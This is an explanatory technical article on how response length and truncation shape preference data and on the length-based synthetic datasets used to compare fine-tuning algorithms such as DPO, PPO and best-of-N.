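# Length Bias and Truncation in Preference Datasets Used to Test Fine-Tuning Algorithms

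## Preference fine-tuning and the places where length enters

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language-model training in which developers adjust a model using comparisons between responses. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled preferred and the other dispreferred. Human labels are expensive and hard to check, so researchers who want to compare training algorithms sometimes build artificial pairs in which response length decides the label. In the simplest version, the shorter response is always preferred. Anyone can then count the words in the trained model's responses to check whether training achieved its goal.

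Length can decide a preference label by design, but it can also distort labels by accident in ordinary preference data. Length bias is the tendency of labels, or of the models and judges that learn from them, to favour a response for its length, regardless of its quality. Knowing how training on a preference pair changes the model helps explain both cases.

### From pairs to a score

Training on preferences usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good example responses. This starting model is called the reference policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model that produces outputs). Developers typically sample two responses to each prompt from it, and a person, another model or a fixed rule picks one. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Lambert also describes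 pairs that need no human, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to the same mathematics problem. Pairs labelled by length are of the same kind.

Most methods assume that every response has a hidden score $r$ and that labels reflect these scores with some noise. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

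Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to the same prompt $x$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their scores. Suppose a labeller's hidden score falls by one point for every 100 words. A 100-word response scores −1 and a 200-word response scores −2, so the labeller picks the shorter one with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If the longer response has 400 words instead, the gap is 3 points and the probability rises to about 0.95. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so pairs can only determine differences between scores. In the extreme case where the shorter response always wins, the probability is 1 however small the difference in length, and no finite scores produce exactly that.

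A reward model is a language model that developers have converted to output a single number for a prompt and response. They fit it by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. A reward model that puts the preferred response one point ahead incurs a loss of 0.31 on that pair. One that puts it a point behind incurs 1.31.

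The fitted score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the gold reward, the true scoring rule an experimenter uses to judge the result. The gold reward is a formula in a length experiment, but nobody can write it down for human preferences.

Training then looks for a policy $\pi_\theta$ that earns a high reward without moving too far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

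The second term is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The objective's exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point reward advantage multiplies the odds between two responses by about 22,000; with $\beta = 1$, by about 2.7. In theory, even a response that the reference policy almost never produces can therefore become common. In practice, the algorithm has to find such responses, and the proxy reward has to be accurate for them. Both depend on coverage,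 which is how much the responses in the preference data overlap with those the reference policy is likely to produce.

The penalty adds up token by token (a token is a word or word fragment). As *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out, each step's divergence is zero or more, so longer responses tend to lose more reward. To counter this, the paper added a bonus for longer responses.

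### Seven algorithms

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts the common algorithms by three properties. On-policy sampling means training on responses freshly generated by the model being trained. Sample reuse means taking more than one gradient step on the same fresh response. A negative gradient lowers the probability of dispreferred or low-scoring responses.

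PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples responses from the current model, scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It takes several steps on each batch, and the model changes between steps. PPO therefore compares a response's current probability with its probability when it was sampled, and limits the update when the ratio is too far from 1.

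REINFORCE also samples from the current model, but takes one step per sample. It multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by a normalised reward, which is the response's score minus the batch average, divided by the standard deviation. A response one standard deviation below average gets a multiplier of −1, so the update lowers its probability.

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) is supervised training in which each response is weighted in proportion to $\exp(r/\beta)$, with $\beta$ now acting as a temperature. At $\beta = 1$, responses one standard deviation above and below average get weights of about 2.7 and 0.37. Both weights are positive, so RWR also trains the model to imitate the poor response, but less strongly. The poor response's probability can still fall because probabilities must sum to one, but the loss does not directly lower it.

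Best-of-N draws $N$ responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the model on it as if it were a reference answer. Both RWR and best-of-N can run offline, on a fixed dataset, or online, drawing new responses as the model changes.

Pref-FT is supervised training on the preferred response in every pair. It ignores the dispreferred one.

DPO (direct preference optimisation) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the exact solution above so that the reward appears in terms of the policy: $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs:

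$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. Here $\rho_w$ is the probability that the model in training gives the preferred response, divided by the probability that the reference policy gives it, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the dispreferred response. The quantity $\beta \log \rho$ is a response's implicit reward. The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, with most weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently puts in the wrong order.

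IPO uses the same two log-ratios as DPO but a squared loss. DPO's loss keeps shrinking as the gap between the log-ratios grows, whereas IPO's loss is smallest when the gap equals a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$. The setting $\tau$ controls how far the policy may depart from the reference. This difference matters for length labels because, when the labelling rule has no noise, nothing in DPO's loss stops the gap from widening.

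The grouping below is that of Tajwar and colleagues.

| Algorithm | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| REINFORCE | yes | no | yes |
| RWR and best-of-N, online | yes | yes | no |
| RWR and best-of-N, offline | no | not applicable | no |
| Pref-FT | no | not applicable | no |
| DPO and IPO | no | not applicable | yes |

On-policy sampling produces new responses, but their scores come from a reward model trained on the same pairs DPO uses. Because this adds no new labels, any advantage from sampling is less obvious than it sounds.

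The explicit and implicit rewards also differ in practice. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model and a DPO model on the same human comparisons of summaries, in the same order. DPO's implicit reward predicted held-out labels less accurately than the reward model did at all three model sizes. They suspect one reason is that the reward model's loss acts only on the final token, while DPO's acts on every token in the response.

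### The end-of-sequence token

A language model writes one token at a time and must learn to stop by producing a special end-of-sequence token. Huang and colleagues append this token to every response in their training data. They warn against the common shortcut of also using it as padding to fill out short sequences. Training code ignores padding, so a model trained that way never learns to end a summary and often runs on.

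The end-of-sequence token matters just as much for scoring, because reward models in this tradition take their score from the output at that token. In PPO as *Back to Basics* (2024) describes it, every earlier token receives only the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues found that their reward models' outputs at other tokens were almost all negative and had no valid meaning. A response cut off at a length limit has no end-of-sequence token, so its score is undefined.

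Developers patch this with the EOS trick, which gives a fixed low reward to any response without an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. Huang and colleagues use −1, on a scale where human-written reference summaries average 0. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives −10 as an example. The trick makes rewards well defined, but it also penalises any response that has not finished by the length limit. An experiment on length that uses it therefore adds a second length preference to the one under study.

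### Where length gets in

Length can enter through the labels. People and AI judges may favor longer answers, as surveys of real preference data have found. Experimenters can also write rules that explicitly use length to choose the preferred response. Tajwar and colleagues built three such scenarios. In the first, the shorter response wins. In the second, the response closest to a typical length wins. In the third, the shorter response wins again, but in data where they had truncated most of the responses.

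The lengths of the responses matter as well as the labelling rule, because a labeller can only choose between the two texts shown. A pair of equal length carries no information about length preference. The same rule can favour longer responses in one dataset and shorter ones in another. If the rule prefers whichever response is closest to 200 words, and every response in the dataset is under 200, the longer one always wins and a reward model gets no evidence that a response can be too long. In the summarisation data that Huang and colleagues used, the reference summaries for supervised training had at most 53 tokens, while responses in the preference pairs had up to 169. Preferred and dispreferred responses in those pairs had similar median lengths, at 32 and 30 tokens.

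Length also enters through truncation, when a limit cuts a response off before its natural end. This happens for three quite different reasons.

- Experimenters may cut responses in the dataset deliberately, to change which lengths the pairs contain. The point is usually to lower coverage, so that the data no longer resemble what the reference policy writes.
- Preprocessing may enforce a maximum length so that examples fit in memory. Huang and colleagues limit prompts to 512 tokens and drop the last paragraph of an overlong post instead of cutting mid-sentence; one prompt went from 519 tokens to 449. A limit that reaches into the response is more troublesome, because the label may predate the cut. If a 300-token and a 600-token response both end up at 256 tokens, the training code sees two equally long texts and a label that still records which was shorter.
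- A cap on generation stops the model while it is writing, either when developers collect responses for the pairs or during training itself. Tajwar and colleagues allow 256 new tokens.

Generation caps can affect a large share of the data. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which initially truncated about 40% of responses. These typically scored 0 because the final answer was missing, even when the full response would have been correct. Those scores came from checking answers, not from preference pairs, but in preference training too, a truncated response may score low mostly because of the cap rather than what the model wrote.

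### Why length suits a test

Human preferences are slow and expensive to collect compared with word counts, which cost almost nothing and come out the same every time. Lambert estimates that a serious collection effort costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and says a contract of around $500,000, which is on the small side, takes about six weeks to deliver. Human preferences are also hard to predict. Huang and colleagues' largest reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, agreed with held-out human choices about 69% of the time, and their 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance on one batch of annotations.

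The larger advantage is that an experimenter can watch the gold reward during training. Huang and colleagues had two runs with their smallest model in which the training reward climbed as intended, yet GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time. On inspection, the model had been running words together without spaces. Only the judge's ratings revealed the problem. But GPT-3.5 was itself a stand-in for human judges, as is the "gold" reward that Tajwar and colleagues use in their larger experiments on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for methods that learn from feedback. Their length scenarios need no stand-in. They plot average response length beside the proxy reward at each gradient step, so a gap between what the algorithm optimises and what it should achieve is visible as soon as it appears.

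The optimum is also known, because when the shorter response is always preferred, the best possible response has length zero. An empty answer is useless, so a high gold reward in such a test is evidence that the algorithm can reach a target, but not that the resulting model is good.

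## What surveys of real preference datasets show about length

Unlike the length scenarios, ordinary preference data come with no stated rule about length, so researchers have to infer its influence from the labels. Most surveys find that preferred responses are somewhat longer than dispreferred ones, but the size of the gap varies widely between datasets and depends on how researchers measure it.

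### Three measures that can disagree

Let $d$ be the length of the preferred response minus the length of the dispreferred one. Researchers summarise $d$ in three main ways.

- The mean length difference is the average of $d$ over all pairs. A positive value means that preferred responses are longer on average.
- The share of pairs won by the longer response counts how often $d$ is positive and ignores its size. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) uses a version of this measure, "length heuristic accuracy", to study how reward models come to rely on length.
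- A regression predicts the label from the difference in length. In its simplest form, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is $\sigma(b(\ell_1 - \ell_2))$, where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the two lengths and the slope $b$ is fitted to the data. Researchers can add other features to the regression, to ask whether length still matters when those are equal. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) does the reverse, and holds the difference in word count fixed while it estimates the effects of other features.

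Suppose a dataset has ten pairs. The preferred response is 10 words longer in nine of them and 90 words shorter in the tenth. The mean difference is $(9 \times 10 - 90)/10 = 0$, yet the longer response is preferred in 90% of the pairs.

Like the mean difference, the best-fitting $b$ in the simple regression is exactly 0 here. The slope of the log-likelihood at $b = 0$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum d$, which is zero for these ten pairs, and the log-likelihood has only one peak. When length is the only predictor and there is no intercept, $b$ always has the same sign as the mean difference, so it is not an independent check on the mean. If the researcher caps every difference at 10 words, $b$ becomes $\ln(9)/10 \approx 0.22$ per word, which corresponds to odds of nine to one in favour of a response that is 10 words longer.

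Pairs like the tenth do seem to occur. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) builds preference pairs from the outputs of small, weak models, and the chosen responses are generally shorter than the rejected ones. The paper suggests this is because the weak models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the generation limit. A few such rejected responses can pull down the mean length difference (chosen minus rejected) even if the longer response is chosen in most other pairs. A higher limit lets these responses grow longer, which lowers the mean difference further but doesn't change the share of pairs in which the longer response is chosen.

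### What the datasets contain

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) report the broadest survey in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They compared chosen and rejected responses in 14 preference datasets popular on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They found that the chosen responses were generally longer, and take this as a sign of length bias in human labelling.

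The survey is good evidence that developers often train on data that favour longer responses, but weaker evidence about what people like, because several of the datasets do not record human choices between two model responses. One is a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 text replaces the preferred responses. Another pairs human experts' answers with ChatGPT's. A third takes its labels from a reward model. At least two more are mixtures of other datasets, so some pairs may appear more than once in the survey.

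*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gives exact lengths for two datasets with human labels, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues and the TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts. The lengths are apparently in tokens, the unit the paper uses in its own training method.

| Dataset | Preferred, mean | Dispreferred, mean | Preferred, median | Dispreferred, median |
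|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 79.6 | 75.7 | 57 | 51 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 37.9 | 35.2 | 36 | 34 |

Both gaps are small compared with the spread of lengths. For the dialogues, the standard deviation is about 74, and the difference in means is around a twentieth of that. For the summaries, the difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The dialogue means are also far above the medians, because a minority of responses are very long. The means in the table give the average length difference, but not how often the longer response won, because that depends on which responses were paired.

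Park and colleagues report that standard DPO models trained on these datasets wrote answers about twice as long on average, even though the length gap in the data was small.

UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of scored model responses, looks more balanced. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, plotted its length differences and found them almost normally distributed and "almost unbiased". GPT-4 assigned the scores (*When Data is the Algorithm*, 2025), so this finding is about an AI judge's labels. Hu and colleagues included two processed versions of UltraFeedback among their 14 datasets, but they described the direction of the length bias only in general terms, so it is unclear whether those two lean towards longer responses.

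Chen and colleagues made the plot for comparison with their own data. They had sampled several responses to each prompt from a DPO-trained model and used that model's implicit reward to pick the best and worst. The best responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the worst.

Newer measurements give conflicting results. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, examined 155,577 human choices from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The shorter response won 40.3% of pairs by character count, measured before any truncation, and 40.1% by word count. The total includes pairs of equal length, so the longer response won just under 60% at most.

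Other datasets show almost no length gap. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and most differences are close to zero. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports largely similar statistics for chosen and rejected responses in the data for Tülu 3, an openly released model.

Preferred responses can also be shorter than rejected ones. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) describes pairs built by on-policy sampling, in which the median length difference was −16 for prompts from UltraFeedback and −30 for prompts from HelpSteer2. A negative median means the preferred response was shorter in at least half of the pairs. UltraFeedback's prompts can therefore yield a balanced dataset or one that leans towards short responses, depending on who writes the responses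 and who labels them.

### What "unbiased" can mean

Chen and colleagues wanted their own pairs to be "length-unbiased", and they defined this by the mean. They subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per character from each response's reward, relabelled the pairs, and searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the average length difference closest to zero:

$$\alpha^\star = \arg\min_\alpha \big|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,|y_w| - |y_l|\,]\,\big|$$

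Here $|y|$ is a response's length in characters. At $\alpha = 0.023$ the average fell from 1,031 characters to −21. The ten-pair dataset above would pass this test perfectly, even though always guessing the longer response would get 90% of its labels right.

A plot that is symmetric around zero, as UltraFeedback's nearly is, is better evidence that a dataset is balanced than a mean of zero, because symmetry implies that the longer response wins about as often as it loses, and by similar margins. But opposite length preferences in different groups of prompts can still cancel out. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) found a length difference close to zero across preference pairs tailored to different kinds of users. The pairs for AI professors, however, strongly favoured longer answers, perhaps on the assumption that professors want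 all the details. A model that can infer the kind of user from the prompt could learn that preference from a dataset that looks balanced overall.

A linear regression can also miss a preference that changes with the size of the gap in length. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and AI judges across languages, plotted how often the longer answer won against the difference in word count. AI judges chose the longer answer about 60% of the time across gaps of 40 to 100 words, and humans favoured it slightly more. The longer answer's advantage shrank when the gap exceeded 100 words. The paper's tentative explanation is that very long answers contained gibberish, since the models were weak in some of the languages.

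Filtering a dataset after collection can also easily upset its length balance. Driss and colleagues tried several methods that score each training pair by its estimated contribution to performance on science, mathematics and coding questions, and kept only the top-scoring pairs. When a method called TracIn kept 10% of the Arena data, the shorter response won 80.6% of the remaining pairs, compared with 39.9% in a random 10%. TracIn does not select for length, but it changed the data from favouring long responses to strongly favouring short ones.

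It therefore seems best to call a dataset "unbiased" only with respect to a stated measure and set of pairs. For training, the relevant set is the pairs that remain after filtering and truncation.

### Why a correlation does not prove bias

Even a large and consistent length gap between chosen and rejected responses may reflect a preference for useful content rather than for length itself. Suppose one answer to a question about a broken router gives a single step in 40 words, and another gives all the steps in 120. A labeller who cares only about fixing the router picks the second, so the longer response becomes the preferred one in the dataset. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour detail and that some prompts explicitly ask for it.

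The source of the responses can also create a length gap. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, short texts are more common among the rejected responses. But many of the chosen responses come from large proprietary models, while most of the rejected ones come from smaller models. If larger models write longer and better answers, a judge who ignores length will still choose longer answers more often. The paper therefore does not interpret the pattern as a verbosity bias.

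A dataset can also look balanced when its labeller is biased toward longer answers. If the shorter answers are usually more accurate, the labeller's preferences for length and accuracy may offset each other, so that long and short answers win equally often.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses regression to relate people's ratings to features of the responses, controlling for the prompt, the model that wrote the response and its position on the screen. Length had the strongest association with ratings. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings. In later turns, where people compared two samples from the same model, the figure for length was 1.84. Because longer responses still tended to get higher ratings when the model was the same, the association is harder to explain entirely by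 better models writing more, though it could still reflect fuller content.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) includes length, unique content and several features of the citations in its regressions on answers to scientific questions. Unique content is an estimate of how much of an answer's meaning is missing from the other answer. In SciArena (12,249 comparisons), one standard deviation of extra length lowered the chance of winning by 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while more unique content raised it by 4.2 points. In ResearchQA (169 comparisons), length raised the chance by 21.4 points and unique content had no significant effect.

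SciArena deserves more weight here because it is over 70 times larger than ResearchQA and covers 23 models, whereas every ResearchQA pair comes from the same two. If one of those two models tends to write longer and better answers, the estimated effect of length will include that model's advantage. Hou and colleagues stress that their estimates are correlations, and suggest that differences in annotators, collection methods and response pairs may explain the disagreement.

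They also gave the same pairs to AI judges. On SciArena, Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer responses, while the human experts showed no reliable length preference. Because the texts were identical, the difference must come from the judging. Part of it may be a preference for content rather than length, because the AI judges also rewarded unique content much more than the humans did. Adding an instruction against length bias to the prompt left at least 97% of the AI judges' decisions unchanged.

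An independent measure of quality would strengthen the case for length bias. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) provides a partial one for medical answers. It found that the winning responses were systematically longer but did not score higher on the criteria that matter for patient safety. Labellers may still have valued something else in the longer answers, such as clearer explanation.

### Splitting quality into desirability and information

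Hu and colleagues tried to say what judges reward when they reward length. They propose that the quality $Q$ an annotator $e$ sees in a response $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the annotator accepts the response. It reflects qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the response. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much content the response adds to what the instruction already determines, and find that it rises with word count.

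To test the two parts, they had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions under different prompts. GPT-4 then compared each set of answers with its own ordinary answers, so a 50% win rate means no difference. One group of prompts aimed to change desirability while keeping entropy about the same. Answers that were deliberately biased, illogical, toxic or padded with trivia won far less than half the time, while answers written to be logical or relevant won more than half. Repeating the ordinary answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%.

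A second experiment aimed to vary the amount of information in the answers. Answers written to be concise won 16.0% of comparisons, and detailed answers won 65.8%. With human evaluators, the rates were 10.8% and 61.6%. When GPT-4 wrote answers within set length ranges, its win rate rose from 20.7% for answers averaging 146 words to 71.2% at 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913 words, although entropy was still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, such as weaker consistency.

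The copy-and-paste result is the most informative, because it suggests that GPT-4 does not reward length alone. The equation has less support. It assumes that a probability can be added to an entropy, and because the experiments change one part at a time, their results would fit many other formulas equally well. The prompts are also imprecise. Asking for "all relevant aspects" may make an answer more correct as well as more informative, which would change desirability too. Entropy also does not distinguish useful information from trivia, since the padded answers had about as much entropy as the ordinary ones and still lost.

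The choice of judge also matters. GPT-4 wrote the answers, supplied the baseline and did most of the judging, which Hu and colleagues list as a limitation. The findings held with Llama3-70B as the judge, but the copied answers had a much higher win rate with the smaller Llama3-8B, so a weak judge may favour length even where it adds no information. Labels from such a judge would be length-biased in the strict sense, but the gap in average length would look the same as one produced by labellers who wanted fuller answers.

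## How datasets with a built-in length preference are made

An experimenter can build a length preference into a dataset by collecting prompts, obtaining two responses to each, measuring both lengths, and choosing the preferred response by a length rule set in advance. Tajwar and colleagues built their three length scenarios, Min Length, Mode Length and Skew Length, this way.

The datasets are a middle ground between human preferences and a toy problem that gives algorithms the gold reward directly. With these datasets, an algorithm still has to learn that reward from preference pairs.

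### Prompts, responses and the reward model

In the AlpacaFarm experiment by Tajwar and colleagues, the reference policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, writes both responses to each prompt. They describe the length datasets in less detail and do not say where those datasets' prompts came from. The uncut responses in Skew Length come from the reference policy, so those in the other two datasets probably do too.

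The labelling rules ignore the prompt, but the choice of prompts still affects how long the responses are. A request for an essay produces longer responses than a request for the capital of France. The two responses to a prompt also need to differ in length, and random sampling produces this variation. In the settings that Tajwar and colleagues list, the model draws each token from its full probability distribution. If it always chose the most likely token, both responses would be identical.

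The settings include a Pythia reward model with 410 million parameters for the algorithms that need one. It is smaller than the policy whose responses it scores, and it learns from labels that record which response won but not by how much.

Very different scores can therefore fit the Min Length labels. Let $\ell$ be the length of a response in words. The scores $-\ell/100$ and $-\ln \ell$ both rank the shorter response higher in every pair. Under $-\ell/100$, shortening a response from 200 words to 100 gains 1 point, while shortening it from 20 to 10 gains 0.1. Under $-\ln \ell$, each change gains 0.69. Because the KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, an algorithm might stop shortening responses much earlier with the first score than with the second.

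### Min Length

In Min Length, the shorter response wins, and the gold reward rises as length falls, reaching its maximum at length zero. Tajwar and colleagues designed this scenario so that the reference policy rarely produces the best responses. They argue that real preference data have a similar structure, citing evidence that labels usually favour much longer responses than those in the human-written data. In Min Length, the best responses are much shorter than the usual ones instead.

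They do not explain the reversal, but a preference for short responses has a practical advantage because length cannot go below zero. If longer responses always won, the best length would be whatever generation limit the experimenter had set.

A complete rule must also cover ties, which Tajwar and colleagues do not mention. A limit on generation length makes ties more common. If a fifth of responses independently reached the 256-token limit, both responses would be 256 tokens long in 4% of pairs. An experimenter could drop tied pairs or label them at random, though random labels would add some noise to an otherwise exact rule.

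### Mode Length

In Mode Length, the response whose length is closest to 203 wins. The gold reward can be $-|\ell - 203|$, where $\ell$ is the response's length, or any other score that decreases as the distance from 203 grows. The best policy always produces responses of length 203.

Tajwar and colleagues describe 203 as the average length in the dataset in one place and as the mode, or most common length, of the reference policy's responses in another. On their project page, they refer instead to the mode of the preference dataset. The average and the mode are equal only for some distributions, such as a symmetrical one with a single peak.

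The ambiguity does not change the labels, which depend only on the number, but it does affect the claim that the reference policy already writes near the best length. If half of its responses had about 100 words and the other half about 306, the average would be 203, but the model would almost never write a response of that length. If 203 is the most common length, the claim is better supported, though many responses may still be much shorter or longer.

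The usual measures of length bias can fail to detect this rule. If lengths are distributed symmetrically around 203 and the two responses in a pair are independent, the longer response is preferred half the time and the mean length difference between chosen and rejected responses is zero, even though length determines every label.

### Skew Length

In Skew Length, the shorter response again wins, but Tajwar and colleagues first truncate each response, with 95% probability, to a length drawn from an exponential distribution. The remaining 5% are ordinary samples from the reference policy, included so that the data still cover a broader range of lengths.

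The density of an exponential distribution is highest at zero and falls steadily. If the mean is 50 words, about 18% of draws are below 10 words and fewer than 2% are above 203. Most truncated responses are therefore short, and a few are very short. "Truncate" most naturally means that a response shorter than the draw keeps its full length.

One pair is enough to show how the three scenarios differ. Response A has 120 words and response B has 210.

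| Scenario | Length of A | Length of B | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | 120 | 210 | A, because it is shorter |
| Mode Length | 120 | 210 | B, because it is 7 words from 203 and A is 83 words away |
| Skew Length, with B cut to 30 words before labelling | 120 | 30 | B, because it is now shorter |

B wins under Mode Length with its full text, but it wins under Skew Length because 180 of its words have been removed. The content of those words has no effect on the label.

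### How short the truncated data become

The effect of the cut depends on the mean of the exponential distribution, which Tajwar and colleagues do not report. The calculation is simple for any assumed mean $m$. Let $L$ be the original length and $T$ the random draw, so that the truncated length is the smaller of the two. The expected value of a non-negative quantity is the integral of the probability that it exceeds $t$. Here that probability is $e^{-t/m}$ up to $L$ and zero beyond it, so

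$$\mathbb{E}[\min(L,T)] = \int_0^L e^{-t/m}\,dt = m\left(1 - e^{-L/m}\right)$$

With $L = 203$ and an illustrative $m = 50$, the result is about 49. The original length hardly matters here because the draw is nearly always shorter. The table gives results for other means, assuming that every response originally has 203 words.

| Assumed mean $m$ | Average length of responses selected for cutting | Share of those left whole because the draw was too long | Average length in the whole dataset |
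|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | under 0.1% | 34 |
| 50 | 49 | 1.7% | 57 |
| 100 | 87 | 13% | 93 |
| 200 | 128 | 36% | 131 |

The last column includes the 5% of ordinary samples. At $m = 25$, the dataset barely resembles the reference policy's output. At $m = 200$, more than a third of the responses selected for cutting are unchanged, and the skew is much milder. Tajwar and colleagues plot the lengths and call the distribution significantly skewed, which is more consistent with a smaller mean, but anyone repeating the experiment would need the actual value.

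The mix of pairs also depends on whether the procedure selects single responses or whole pairs for truncation. If it selects each response independently, it truncates both responses in $0.95^2 = 90.25\%$ of pairs, exactly one in $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$, and neither in $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, only about 25 would then compare two ordinary responses. If it selects whole pairs, 500 would, and no pair would compare an ordinary response with a truncated one.

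These mixed pairs are useful for training a reward model because they compare a response typical of the reference policy with a much shorter one. Without them, the reward model would have to generalize to long responses mostly from comparisons between short ones, since few pairs contain two ordinary responses.

### What the published description leaves open

The published description does not specify the exponential's mean, the unit of length, whether cutting came before or after labelling, or how the end-of-sequence token was handled. Tajwar and colleagues have released their code and the three datasets, where these details could be checked. Reasoning can also narrow down some of the answers.

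The figure of 203 could be in words or tokens. Tajwar and colleagues label their plot of the data "word length", but set the generation limit in tokens. English text typically needs about four tokens for every three words, so 203 words would be around 270 tokens, which is over the limit of 256. If they generated the dataset's responses under that limit, 203 is more likely to be in tokens. They could have used a higher limit when they built the datasets, so this is only a reasonable guess.

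The order of cutting and labelling has a much larger effect. Suppose the procedure labels the pair above when A has 120 words and B has 210, and then cuts B to 30. A keeps its label as the preferred response, although it is now four times as long as B. A reward model trained on this pair would learn to score longer responses higher.

This would happen often. Let $L_1$ be the original length of the shorter response, and suppose the procedure draws a separate cut-off for each response. The originally longer response ends up shorter when its draw is below both $L_1$ and the other response's draw. The probability of this is

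$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-2L_1/m}\right)$$

For $L_1 = 120$ and $m = 50$, it is 49.6%. Across all pairs, including those with only one selected response or none, about 49% of the labels would contradict the rule. The labels would then carry almost no information about the length of the text that the algorithm sees.

Tajwar and colleagues probably labelled the Skew Length pairs after cutting the responses, or relabelled them then. Their project page describes Skew Length as a modification of the Min Length dataset, which might suggest that the labels came first, but their training runs made responses much shorter in this scenario. That would be surprising if nearly half the labels were wrong. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model could learn a little from old labels by favouring openings that usually lead to short answers.

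Truncation also removes the end-of-sequence token unless the code adds a new one. If the code adds one, the preferred responses train the model to stop abruptly, often in the middle of a sentence. If it does not, Pref-FT would train on the end token almost only in the few responses that were not truncated, so the model could learn to keep writing past the point where its examples broke off. The missing token would also cause problems for reward models that compute their score at that token.

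Two research groups could follow the published description of Skew Length and get different results for the same algorithm because only one of them added the end token. The difference would look like a property of the algorithm.

### The two-by-two design

Tajwar and colleagues chose the three scenarios to vary two conditions: whether the reward peaks among responses that the reference policy often generates, and whether the preference data resemble the responses it generates. The second condition concerns coverage, which *The Importance of Online Data* uses to compare online reinforcement learning, such as PPO, with offline methods such as DPO.

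| | Data overlap strongly with the reference policy | Data overlap weakly with the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward peak overlaps with the reference policy | Mode Length | not tested |
| Reward peak lies elsewhere | Min Length | Skew Length |

The design allows two direct comparisons. Mode Length and Min Length differ in where the reward peaks, but in both the data overlap strongly with the reference policy. Min Length and Skew Length have the same reward but different data.

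Tajwar and colleagues also propose a measure for each of the two conditions. The measure for the peak is a divergence between the reference policy and $\exp(r^*)$, where $r^*$ is the gold reward. Exponentiating the reward gives high-scoring responses more weight, so in Min Length nearly all the weight falls on very short responses. The measure for coverage is the average probability that the reference policy assigns to the dataset's responses.

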